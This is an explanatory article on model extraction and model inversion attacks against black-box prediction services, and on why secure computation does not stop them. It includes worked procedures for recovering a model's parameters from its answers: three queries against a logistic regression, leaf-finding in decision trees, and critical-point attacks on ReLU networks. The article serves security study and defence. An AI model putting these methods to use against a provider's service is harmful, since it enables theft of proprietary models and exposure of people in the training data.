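# Model Extraction and Model Inversion on Black-Box Machine-Learning Services, and What Secure Computation Does Not Prevent

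## What a prediction service reveals and what secure computation hides

Model extraction and model inversion are attacks on machine-learning models that use only the answers the models return. In model extraction, an outsider sends inputs to someone else's model, records the outputs and builds a copy from them. In model inversion, the outsider uses the outputs to infer information about the model's training data. These attacks matter most to companies that sell predictions online, which keep their models and training data secret but must answer every paying customer.

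Secure computation is a group of techniques, most of them cryptographic, for computing on data without seeing it. In a prediction service, it lets a customer get a prediction without the provider learning the input or the customer receiving the model. The customer still sees the prediction, so how much secure computation helps against extraction and inversion depends on how much the predictions reveal about the model and its training data.

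### The provider, the client and their secrets

The usual commercial arrangement is called machine learning as a service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that hosts models and typically charges by the query. The company is the provider and the customer is the client. A query is one input, which the client sends through a programming interface (API), together with the output that comes back. Clients need little expertise and no hardware of their own, and they cannot see the model's design or the numbers inside it. A client who can only send queries has black-box access.

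Most such models are neural networks, which perform simple arithmetic in a long sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers *a* by a table of weights *A*, adds a list of biases *B*, and applies a fixed function *g*, giving *g*(*Aa* + *B*). A common choice for *g* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. In training, the developer adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs on a large set of examples, the training data, are close to the desired ones. Any trace that a training example leaves is in the parameters, and every output is calculated from them, so a single output can carry information about both the parameters and the training data.

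Providers have a financial interest in keeping their models' parameters secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model with 340 million parameters that cost about $61,000 per training run, and adds that finding a good design often costs more than the final run. Leading models now cost far more. The training data may also be expensive, and it may contain medical records, photographs or private messages of people who never dealt with the provider's clients.

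The client also has an input to protect, such as a scan, a contract or unreleased source code. Companies have long encrypted such data on disk and in transit, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, which then sits unencrypted in the provider's memory.

### What comes back from a query

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its last layer produces 1,000 raw numbers, the logits, one for each category. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

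*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of category *i*. With only three categories and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the confidence scores, and the category with the highest score is the label. The provider decides how much of this to send. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels, from least to most:

- the label alone;
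- the label and its confidence score;
- the labels and scores of the few most likely categories;
- the scores of all categories;
- the logits of all categories.

A client who holds any item on this list can compute every item above it, so each item is at least as useful to an attacker as those above it. The logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference between their logits, ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ. A full set of unrounded scores therefore determines all the logits up to a shared constant, and the last step on the list adds only that constant.

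A prediction service can reveal far more by returning logits than by returning only a label. One label out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, whereas 1,000 logits, each stored as a 64-bit number, take up 64,000 bits. These figures are upper limits on how much an answer can reveal about a secret. The actual amount may be smaller because many of the bits may repeat what the attacker already knows.

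Embeddings and generated text do not fit neatly on the list. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a text or an image so that similar items get similar lists. Clients use embeddings for search. An embedding is close to the model's internal computation, so it resembles the logits more than the label. Generated text is more like a string of labels. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a score for every token in its vocabulary and then choosing one. Many services return only the chosen tokens, and *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private use of language models, assumes this. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits, but an answer of 500 tokens can carry about 8,300. Unlike a label, the answer can also repeat a passage of the training data word for word.

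### Four kinds of attack

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts these attacks by direction. Model extraction goes from one model to another. Model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction go from a model back to its data.

In model extraction, the attacker queries the target model and uses its answers to build a substitute that behaves like it. The attacker can then run the substitute on their own hardware without paying fees and inspect its parameters.

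In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs, often with similar public data, to reconstruct inputs or attributes that are typical of the training data or belong to someone in it. The attacker might reconstruct a face resembling someone whose photographs trained a recognition system, or infer the probable genotype of a patient whose other details they already knew. NIST (2025) cautions that inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly recover the originals.

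In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to decide, with more or less confidence, whether it was in the training data. Even this yes-or-no answer can do harm. If the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, a yes implies that the person has the disease.

Training-data extraction applies to generative models. The attacker prompts the model until it outputs memorised passages of its training data, such as somebody's message or a page of a book.

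The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) collects papers that call guessing a missing personal attribute "model inversion", others that call it "attribute inference", and others that treat membership inference as a type of inversion. In its broad sense, model inversion covers recovering both the face and the genotype.

The attacks can also be combined. An attacker who has extracted a copy of the model can attempt inversion on it offline, with full access to its parameters. Membership inference can help an attacker extract memorised text by separating genuine passages from invented ones.

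### Exact, faithful and accurate copies

Much confusion about the seriousness of model extraction comes from mixing up the different things "copying a model" can mean. Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible goals of extraction from strictest to loosest.

An exact copy of a model has the same design and the same value for every parameter. Nobody can recover an exact copy of a ReLU network from its answers alone, because different parameters can give identical behaviour. Suppose a unit computes 3*x* + 1 and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. Doubling the unit's weight and bias and halving the next layer's multiplier gives a unit that computes 6*x* + 2 and applies ReLU, with the result multiplied by 1. The outputs agree for every *x*, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged.

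The best an attacker can still get is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Such a copy is as useful to the attacker as the original and makes the same mistakes. NIST uses "functionally equivalent" for a much weaker condition, that the copy "achieves similar performance at the prediction task".

Below that level, the attacker settles for agreement on the inputs that matter. Fidelity is the probability that copy and original choose the same label for an input drawn from some chosen distribution. Accuracy is the probability that the copy chooses the correct label, whatever the original does. Writing *O* for the original, *Ô* for the copy and *y* for the correct label:

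fidelity = Pr[ label of *Ô*(*x*) = label of *O*(*x*) ]

accuracy = Pr[ label of *Ô*(*x*) = *y* ]

Suppose the original model classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly. A copy that gives the same label as the original on every image has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Another copy that classifies 95 of the images correctly is more accurate than the original, but its fidelity is between 85% and 95%, depending on how many mistakes it shares with the original.

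What an attacker needs from a copied model depends on the motive, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. A thief who wants to offer a competing product needs accuracy and has no use for the original's errors. An attacker on reconnaissance wants the copy as a practice target, for example to find inputs that will fool the original or to test which records its developers trained it on, and for that purpose the errors are the valuable part. A claim that a model was "stolen" means little unless it specifies which goal the attacker reached and on which inputs.

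### Three ways to compute without seeing the data

Secure inference is secure computation applied to a prediction. It aims to hide the client's input from the provider and the model from the client. Cryptographers and hardware makers have developed three quite different ways to do this.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted values, called ciphertexts. If a client encrypts 3 and 4, the provider can add the two ciphertexts without knowing either number. The client, who alone holds the secret key, decrypts the result and gets 7. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure for a neural network. The client sends the encrypted query along with auxiliary keys that allow computation but not decryption. The provider, who holds the unencrypted weights, runs the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result, which the client decrypts.

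The scheme they use, CKKS, supports only addition, multiplication and rotation of the values packed inside a ciphertext. Programmers have to replace ReLU, softmax and other non-linear steps with polynomial approximations. Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications before it needs a computationally intensive refresh, known as bootstrapping. These constraints make the method slow. On several graphics processors, *Cerium* takes 43 seconds to process a prompt for Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, before the first word of the answer appears. This was the first demonstration of its kind and a great improvement on earlier work, but it is much too slow for a chat service. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites the computational overhead of cryptographic methods as the reason for using hardware instead.

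Multiparty computation divides the work among several parties, none of which can work out the data from its own share. The simplest way to divide a number is additive secret sharing. Suppose that all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so that 142 becomes 42. To share the number 42 between Ann and Bob, the client picks a random number for Ann, say 67, and gives Bob 75, because 67 + 75 = 142, which becomes 42. To share a second number, 15, the client gives Ann 88 and Bob 27, because 88 + 27 = 115, which becomes 15. Ann's 67 doesn't help her guess the first number, because she was equally likely to receive any value from 0 to 99 whatever that number was. The same is true of Bob's 75.

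Ann and Bob can now add the two secrets without learning them. Ann adds her shares to get 67 + 88 = 155, which becomes 55. Bob adds his to get 75 + 27 = 102, which becomes 2. Their results add up to 55 + 2 = 57, which is the sum of the secrets, 42 + 15. Multiplying a secret by a number that everybody knows is just as easy, since each of them multiplies their own share by it.

Multiplying two secrets is harder than adding them. If the secrets are *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *b*₁ + *b*₂, with Ann holding the parts numbered 1 and Bob those numbered 2, the product contains the terms *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁, and neither person holds both factors of either one. Lecture notes from Stanford list ways to handle these terms using public-key cryptography or a different kind of sharing. A neural network multiplies secret weights by secret inputs at every layer, so these multiplications and the messages they require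 account for much of the computation and communication. At the end, the parties send their shares of the output to the client, who adds them up. The protection fails if the parties pool their shares before then.

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside such an environment, provided that the environment is attested. Attestation means that the hardware signs a certificate stating which code is running. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) describes how the client checks the certificate, then encrypts the prompt and sends it, so that only the code inside the protected machine can read it. The model runs there on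 unencrypted numbers at close to ordinary speed.

Large companies have mostly chosen this route. Apple, Google and Meta run versions of it in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, and Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one. Users of a protected machine have to trust that the chip maker built it properly and that the published code has no security holes, whereas homomorphic encryption relies on a mathematical assumption.

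### How badly the parties may behave

Any claim that a protocol is secure depends on an assumption about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party, which many papers call honest-but-curious, follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending malformed messages or returning a false result. Protection against malicious parties is stronger but usually requires more computation and communication.

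Much of the work on encrypted inference assumes semi-honest parties. Jayashankar and colleagues make this assumption about both client and provider, and they note that encryption alone would not stop a provider from returning wrong answers. A semi-honest client can still choose queries designed to reveal information about the model, because the protocol leaves the choice of input to the client.

Designs also differ in what they try to hide. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) protects the client's prompt but treats the model's weights as public. *HE-LRM* (2025), a design for encrypted recommendation systems, hides the weights from the client and criticises earlier designs for handing over the embedding tables, the part of the model that turns each item or word into a list of numbers.

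The table lists separately what a party could learn from the service's execution and what the client could learn from its outputs. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude model stealing from their security claims because the client receives the outputs, so the entries on what outputs reveal have to come from experiments and proofs about the outputs.

| Secret | Who might learn it, and how | Ordinary service | Secure inference |
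|---|---|---|---|
| Client's input | The provider, while computing | Yes, the input sits unencrypted in memory | No, apart from its size and similar traces, as long as the encryption, the separation of the share-holders or the hardware holds |
| Model weights | The client, from anything sent besides the output | No, the provider sends only outputs | No, unless the design gives the client part of the model |
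| Model weights | The client, from the outputs | Open question | Open question |
| Training data | The client, from anything sent besides the output | No, the provider sends only outputs | No, unless the design gives the client part of the model |
| Training data | The client, from the outputs | Open question | Open question |

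## What the security proofs promise and what they leave out

Designers of secure-inference protocols usually prove their protocols secure under a precise definition of security. That definition limits what a client can learn from the protocol's messages, but not what the client can learn from the prediction.

### Security by simulation

Defining what it means to learn nothing is hard. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on this kind of proof, gives the example of an eavesdropper who already knows that an encrypted message is in English. After seeing the ciphertext she can still state a true fact about the message, but she didn't get it from the ciphertext. Cryptographers therefore compare her with someone who sees only the length of the message. If that person can work out everything she can, the ciphertext reveals nothing except the length.

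Security proofs for two-party computation compare the real protocol with an imaginary setting that has a trusted third party. Each party privately gives its input to the third party, which computes an agreed function and gives each of them only their own agreed output. Cryptographers call this arrangement the ideal functionality. In reality, the two parties have no such third party and exchange messages instead. A party's view consists of its own input, its own random choices and the messages it receives.

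Call the inputs *x* and *y*, and the agreed outputs *f*₁(*x*, *y*) and *f*₂(*x*, *y*). A protocol keeps the inputs private from semi-honest parties if there are two efficient algorithms, the simulators *S*₁ and *S*₂, such that for all *x* and *y*

*S*₁(*x*, *f*₁(*x*, *y*)) ≈ view₁(*x*, *y*)

*S*₂(*y*, *f*₂(*x*, *y*)) ≈ view₂(*x*, *y*)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length. Each simulator gets only one party's input and output. If it can still produce a view that no efficient test can tell from a real one, the real messages reveal nothing about the other party's input beyond what the output reveals.

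The protocol must also be correct, meaning that the parties get the agreed outputs except with negligible probability. Lindell proves that correctness and the two simulators are enough when the function is deterministic, as it is for an ordinary classifier. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the definition has to compare each view together with the outputs. Otherwise a protocol could pass even if the provider chose the random numbers that determined the client's answer, because those numbers look random on their own.

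### Simulating one multiplication

*Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017) presents MiniONN, a system for private predictions. It uses the additive secret sharing described earlier, with the provider and the client each holding one share of every intermediate value. For example, suppose the provider has a weight of 3 and a bias of 5, the client has the input 4, and arithmetic again keeps only the last two digits. The right answer is 3 × 4 + 5 = 17.

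1. Before the client has any input, the provider encrypts its weight and sends the ciphertext.
2. The client picks two random numbers, 60 and 33, computes 3 × 60 − 33 under encryption and sends back the result. The provider decrypts it and gets 147, which becomes 47.
3. Once the client has its input, it sends 4 − 60, which becomes 44.
4. The provider computes 3 × 44 + 5 + 47 = 184, which becomes 84, and sends it to the client.
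5. The client adds its 33 and gets 117, which becomes 17.

The provider has seen 47 and 44. The client's random numbers, 33 and 60, mask both values, so a simulator for the provider only has to pick two random numbers.

The client has seen a ciphertext and the number 84. Its simulator doesn't have the weight, 3, so it encrypts 0 instead, and the client can't tell the difference without the key. To produce the last message, the simulator subtracts the client's own 33 from the output, 17, which gives −16, or 84 modulo 100. The simulation works only because the security definition gives the simulator the output.

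Real networks have many weights and layers. Between layers, the parties use another technique, garbled circuits, to apply functions such as ReLU to the shares. The proof handles each step in the same way, and only the final result reaches the client in readable form.

### Choosing what to disclose

Designers choose what the ideal functionality reveals, and the theorem protects everything else. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), a faster protocol for image classifiers, gives the client the output of the network's last layer and gives the provider no output. It also lets the client learn the number of layers and the size of each, and lets the provider learn the size of the image. It hides the weights and which layers are convolutional (layers that slide a small filter across the image), whereas MiniONN reveals the filter sizes. A provider can also hide the number and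 size of the layers by adding padding, which takes more computation.

A secure inference protocol always discloses the prediction to the client, but its designers can choose the form. Liu and colleagues note that a protocol can skip the final softmax step and return that step's inputs, the logits, because softmax does not change which category ranks first. This saves computation, but logits are the most revealing kind of output, and an ordinary service might return only a label. A protocol with a correct security proof can therefore reveal more per query than an unencrypted service does.

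### Why black-box attacks carry over

Let *M*(*W*, *x*) be the prediction of a model with parameters *W* for an input *x*. Let *p* be the probability that a given black-box attack, whether extraction, inversion or membership inference, succeeds against an ordinary service using *q* queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers. The definition has two consequences for the same attack on a service that uses secure inference.

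The attack still works if the client runs the secure protocol on each query *x* that the attack calls for. By correctness, the client receives *M*(*W*, *x*) except with a tiny probability *μ*. The chance that any of the *q* answers is wrong is at most *qμ*, so the attack succeeds with probability at least *p* − *qμ*, using the same number of queries as before.

**The client gains almost nothing extra.** Suppose a client follows the protocol *q* times and analyses every message it receives. An attacker on the ordinary service can do almost as well by sending the same queries, giving each input and answer to the simulator, and running the client's analysis on the simulated messages. If the analysis did noticeably better on real messages, it could be used to tell real views from simulated ones, which the privacy proof rules out. The client's gain is at most *qε*, where *ε* is the largest advantage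 any efficient test has in telling them apart in a single run.

Secure computation therefore limits a client to what it could learn through black-box access, but it does not reduce what that access reveals. The allowances for error are too small to matter in practice. If *μ* and *ε* were each one in a trillion, a million queries would change the attack's chance of success by at most two in a million.

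The argument implies that the two services leak equally, but it does not determine how much they leak. For example, secure computation can produce digital signatures with the signing key split among several machines. A sound signature scheme keeps the key safe no matter how many signatures someone collects, because its inventors designed it to. Developers train prediction models to be accurate, and nothing in that process makes it hard to work backwards from the models' answers.

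A protocol may approximate the original model, for example by replacing a smooth function with piecewise polynomials. The agreed function is then the approximate model, and the client can attack that model instead. It is still worth copying if it is close enough to the original to sell.

Security against malicious clients does not prevent black-box attacks, because these attacks only require the client to choose its inputs, which even a semi-honest client may do. Lindell explains that for a malicious client, the simulator must work out which input the client effectively used and make the simulated view consistent with the output for that input. The proof thus reduces every kind of cheating to a choice of input. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) demonstrated that without this stronger guarantee, a cheating client can learn more than black-box access allows.

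The argument that the attack still works relies only on correctness, so it also applies to trusted execution environments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares such hardware to a black box that hides the computation but reveals selected parts of it, such as the output, to selected users. A client who sees the output can run the same attack whether lattice-based cryptography or hardware hides the rest of the computation.

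Some designs also prove to the client that the provider ran the right model. Allen and colleagues describe certificates showing that an output came from the stated program and input. Such certificates protect honest customers from a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but they also let an attacker confirm that every answer came from the stated model. A provider that suspects theft can no longer secretly switch the suspect to a worse model unless the certified program allows it.

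### Three queries against perfect encryption

Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most widely used classifiers. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a bias and turns the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)))

Suppose a company's secret model has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, and the company runs it under encryption that nobody can break. A client encrypts three inputs, the company computes on them without seeing them, and the client decrypts three probabilities.

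The client can undo the last step of the formula by taking the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which equals the sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. When both features are 0, the sum is just the bias, *b*. Setting one feature to 1 adds that feature's weight.

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the client works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
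| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The client now has the whole model and never needs to pay for another prediction. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals barely affects the copy. The parameters computed from the rounded figures in the table are 0.498, 2.000 and −0.996. For the new input (1, 1), the copy and the original both give a probability of 0.818.

A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, the weights and the bias, and each query gives one linear equation. The zero input and the *d* inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are enough to find them all. If the service rejects such unusual inputs, any *d* + 1 plausible ones will work, as long as their equations are independent. With *k* categories instead of two, the logarithms of the score ratios give *k* − 1 equations per query, and *d* + 1 queries still produce a copy that gives the same scores for every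 input. If the service returns only labels, the client has to search for the points where the label changes, which takes more queries.

Encryption can slow an attack like this, but less so as protocols improve. Juvekar and colleagues report that their system, Gazelle, needs 30 milliseconds for one prediction by a small network that recognises handwritten digits, against 297.5 seconds for CryptoNets, an earlier system built on homomorphic encryption. At those speeds, the 101 queries that a model with 100 features requires would take about three seconds with Gazelle and a little over eight hours with CryptoNets. An attacker could shorten the eight hours, because CryptoNets can process many inputs from the same client in one batch.

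### Training on data that nobody sees

Secure computation can also let several hospitals train a model on all their patients without showing one another the records. The inputs are the hospitals' datasets, and the agreed function is the training procedure. The proof shows that no hospital learns more than it could work out from its own records and the agreed output.

The hospitals' access to the trained model depends on what the protocol outputs. If it gives every hospital the finished parameters, each can attack the model with full access. If the parameters stay split among several servers and the hospitals receive only predictions, they have black-box access, like the clients of any secure-inference service. The proof does not limit what the trained model reveals about the patients in either case.

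The output of a secure computation can reveal a private input, even when the model is as simple as an average. Suppose two clinics each hold one patient's measurement and securely compute the average. If the result is 75 and the first clinic's patient measured 60, that clinic can work out that the other patient measured 90, although the computation revealed only the average.

Larger datasets help, but not if the parties run the computation more than once. If the average over nine patients is 50 and the average after a tenth joins is 52, the totals are 450 and 520, so the tenth patient's value is 70. Each run satisfies the security definition. The leak comes from comparing the two outputs, which the trusted third party of the ideal functionality would also have released.

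Parties can also choose their inputs, and the basic definition does not require those inputs to be true. A hospital could add invented records to its dataset without violating it. Designers can require records signed by an outside authority and check the signatures inside the protocol, but this adds overhead and only establishes where the records came from.

Hou, Qian and colleagues, in *ML Defense*, extend the objection to encrypted prediction, private training and collaborative learning, in which parties train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of records. They conclude that these protections are useless against a client who keeps querying. They are right about the cryptographic methods but go too far in including differential privacy, which limits what the outputs can reveal about any one record.

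### What designers claim

Some protocol designers state plainly that their work does not stop these attacks. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protocol that lets a client check that the provider uses a model as accurate as advertised, makes the broadest such statement. It says that model extraction and inversion "fall outside the scope of all 2PC-based secure inference protocols", where 2PC is two-party computation. Its guarantee is that the client learns nothing about the parameters *W* beyond the model's output *M*(*W*, *x*) on input *x* and what it can deduce from that output. *Conan* compares this guarantee with those of earlier protocols, including Delphi. It also describes a fundamental gap between research on machine-learning attacks and research on cryptographic protocols, and suggests building defences against the attacks into the encrypted computation.

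In setting out their assumptions for MiniONN, Liu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that clients could use the service to extract an equivalent or nearly equivalent model, or to infer the training set. They suggest that the provider limit how many requests each client can make, "slowing down or bounding this information leakage". This may help protect a large neural network, but it does little for a logistic regression with 100 features, since any limit that ordinary customers would accept would probably allow the 101 requests needed to extract it. A client can also spread the queries across several accounts.

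The claims get broader in the parts of the work that more people read. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write that "clients learn nothing about the model". Aalto University, where the team worked, says on its project page that the client does not learn sensitive information such as the model's parameters. Both statements are true if they refer only to the protocol's messages. Otherwise, the three queries above contradict them, though not the theorem.

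Juvekar and colleagues also describe their goal more broadly than their definition supports. They imagine a hospital that has trained a model on retinal images and wants to sell diagnoses. Publishing the model would make it impossible to sell and might expose patients, so they propose a protocol that gives the user a prediction "without learning the model". Their formal definition requires the messages to hide the weights. It does not address how much users can infer from the diagnoses, which also affects whether the hospital keeps its business and its patients' privacy.

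The mismatch comes partly from the word "learn". Cryptographers use it for what a party gains from the protocol beyond its agreed output, whereas a hospital manager would naturally include what users can infer from the output. A buyer who wants to know whether a product protects its model can ask what a client could do with an unencrypted service that gave the same answers, because the client could do the same with the encrypted one.

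### What remains protected

Secure inference fully protects the client's input from the provider if the protocol's assumptions hold. The provider receives no output, so its simulator works from only the provider's input. Apart from agreed disclosures such as image size, the provider could have produced everything it sees without the client.

The client never sees the values passed between the network's layers, which makes the weights of a deep network much harder to recover. Each layer computes weighted sums, as a logistic regression does before its last step. A client who could choose the numbers entering a layer with 500 inputs and read the resulting sums could find all its weights with 501 queries, then move on to the next layer. Because the intermediate values are hidden, the client sees only the combined effect of all the layers.

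Secure inference also lets the provider keep control of access. The provider takes part in every prediction, so it can count them, charge for them and refuse to continue, even though it cannot read the queries. Clients who download a model can run it as often as they like without involving the provider.

Extraction is harder if the prediction goes to someone other than the person who supplies the input. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores each payment and only the merchant receives the score. The customer's agreed output is empty, so a customer who follows the protocol learns nothing about the model from it. The merchant sees the scores but not the inputs that produced them, so it cannot set up the equations. This protection ends if the two cooperate. It also weakens if the merchant acts on the score in front of the customer, who learns about as much from a declined card as from a label.

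Keeping the number of queries small can also limit the damage. After 20 queries to a logistic regression with 100 features, the attacker has 20 equations for 101 unknowns, so infinitely many models fit the answers. The Google model with 340 million parameters mentioned earlier would take up about 11 billion bits at 32 bits per parameter. At 10 bits per label, an attacker would need more than a billion labels to determine arbitrary parameters. Trained parameters are far from arbitrary, however, and an attacker who only wants a model that is good at the task can settle for much less than an exact match.

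A query limit protects the people in the training data less than it protects the model. An attacker who wants to know whether one patient's record was used in training may learn enough by submitting that record and checking the confidence of the prediction, without reconstructing the model.

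## Recovering a model's parameters by calculation

The three-query attack on a logistic regression works because each answer gives a linear equation in the model's weights. Decision trees and neural networks do not give such simple equations, but attackers can still calculate the parameters of some of them, often to many decimal places, by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

### Decision trees and other simple models

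A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of tests, such as whether a loan applicant is over 30. The results lead to an end point, or leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches a leaf gets the same score, so there is no equation linking inputs to scores that an attacker could solve.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this sameness in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Two inputs that get the same label and the same score, to several decimal places, have probably reached the same leaf, so the attacker can use the label and score together to identify the leaf.

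Their example is a tree that uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker queries a red object of size 50 and notes the leaf's serial number. Keeping the colour red, they try sizes 0 and 100 and get different numbers, so the tree must test size. Repeatedly halving the interval shows that the leaf changes at 40 and at 60. They then keep the size at 50 and try the other colours, each of which leads to a different leaf from red. The original leaf therefore covers red objects larger than 40 but no larger than 60. The attacker repeats the process from each new leaf until none remain.

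Some services also accept incomplete inputs and return the output for the node of the tree where a missing value stops the computation. The attacker can then start with an empty input and fill in one feature at a time. If filling in a feature changes the answer, the root of the tree tests that feature, and the attacker works down from there.

The team ran eight public trees from BigML, a prediction company, on its own machines and tried both methods on them. A tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 queries with complete inputs and 29,609 with incomplete ones, and both copies matched it on every input tested. Another tree had 193 leaves but only 28 different serial numbers, so the method with complete inputs missed many leaves, and its copy agreed with the original on 92% of the test data. The method with incomplete inputs matched the original on all of the same data with 4,013 queries.

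In some models, the parameters include training examples. A kernel logistic regression, for example, classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Tramèr and colleagues built one that stored 20 handwritten digits, set up 50,000 equations with 1,490 unknowns and solved them numerically. The solution contained recognisable versions of the stored digits.

A provider can return only labels, without scores. Against a linear model such as logistic regression, this makes extraction slower but does not prevent it. The model from the previous section has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, so its label changes where 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 = 0. With *x*₁ fixed at 0, the client searches along *x*₂ and finds the change at 0.5. With *x*₁ fixed at 1, the change is at 2.5. Those two points determine the boundary, and one more label shows which side is which. The client cannot tell this model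 from one with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, but both give the same label for every input.

Lowd and Meek published this attack in 2005. Tramèr and colleagues found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average, compared with 41 when the service returned scores. They did not test label-only attacks on trees. For neural networks with 20 hidden neurons, they trained copies on an average of 108,200 labels per model, and the copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs. Training produces a similar model, but recovering the original's parameters takes a different method.

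### Corners in a ReLU network

Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden units, or neurons, *u* and *v*:

*u* = ReLU(*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 4)

*v* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)

output = 2*u* + 5*v*

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and at each corner some neuron's input passes through zero. Researchers call a model input at a corner a critical point.

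Jagielski and colleagues found a way to locate critical points with few queries. Suppose the attacker holds *x*₂ at 0 and moves *x*₁ from 0 to 10. At *x*₁ = 0 the output is 10 and rises by 5 per unit. At *x*₁ = 10 the output is 72 and rises by 7 per unit. The attacker learns each slope by querying two nearby inputs. If there is only one corner in between, it must be where the two lines meet, at *x*₁ = 4, with an output of 30. A query there returns 30, which confirms it. If there were several corners, the output would almost certainly be different, and the attacker would split the interval and try again.

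At the critical point (4, 0), the attacker measures how the slope changes in three directions.

| Direction of movement through (4, 0) | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ rises | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| *x*₂ rises | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| both rise equally | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Only *u* switches at this point, so the contribution of *v* is the same before and after and cancels out. Each change in slope is therefore the size of a weight in *u* multiplied by the output weight, 2. The changes of 2 and 6 show that the weight on *x*₂ is three times the size of the weight on *x*₁. If both weights had the same sign, moving both inputs together would have changed the slope by 2 + 6 = 8. The actual change is 6 − 2 = 4, so the signs are opposite. The input to *u* is zero at (4, 0), which gives the bias. The attacker now knows that *u* has weights 1 and −3 and bias −4, or weights −1 and 3 and bias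 4, or some multiple of these.

The attacker still has to find out which side of the corner turns *u* on. After treating *v* in the same way, they can calculate the point where both neurons' inputs are zero, (−0.5, −1.5). The output there is 0. Moving from that point by (1, −1) changes the input to *u* but keeps the input to *v* at zero. The output rises to 8, while moving the opposite way leaves it at 0. So *u* is on in the first direction, which fits the weights 1 and −3. These weights give *u* a value of 4 where the output is 8, so the output weight is 2, and the attacker now has all of *u*'s parameters.

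The choice of 1 for the first weight was arbitrary. As explained earlier, no query can reveal the scale of a neuron's weights or the order of the neurons, and neither affects the copy's answers. But the attacker has to get the sign right, because multiplying a neuron's weights by −1 turns it on where it should be off.

### Peeling off the layers

Jagielski and colleagues applied this method to networks with one hidden layer. For networks with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, they needed between 150,000 and 1.2 million queries. The largest copy classified 2 of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits differently from the original.

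*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time. Corners from all the layers appear together, so the attacker first treats every corner as a first-layer corner and calculates the weights. Two corners of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights. Corners from deeper layers give unrelated results, which the attacker discards.

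Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The second layer is harder to recover because the attacker cannot set its inputs directly. Instead, the attacker moves the original input slightly in several random directions, calculates the effect on the first layer's output and solves a set of linear equations for the second layer's weights. About half of the first-layer neurons are off at any given point, and the weights attached to them do not affect the output there, so the attacker combines partial results from several corners of the same second-layer neuron.

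Small errors also accumulate. An error of about one in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which prevented recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits.

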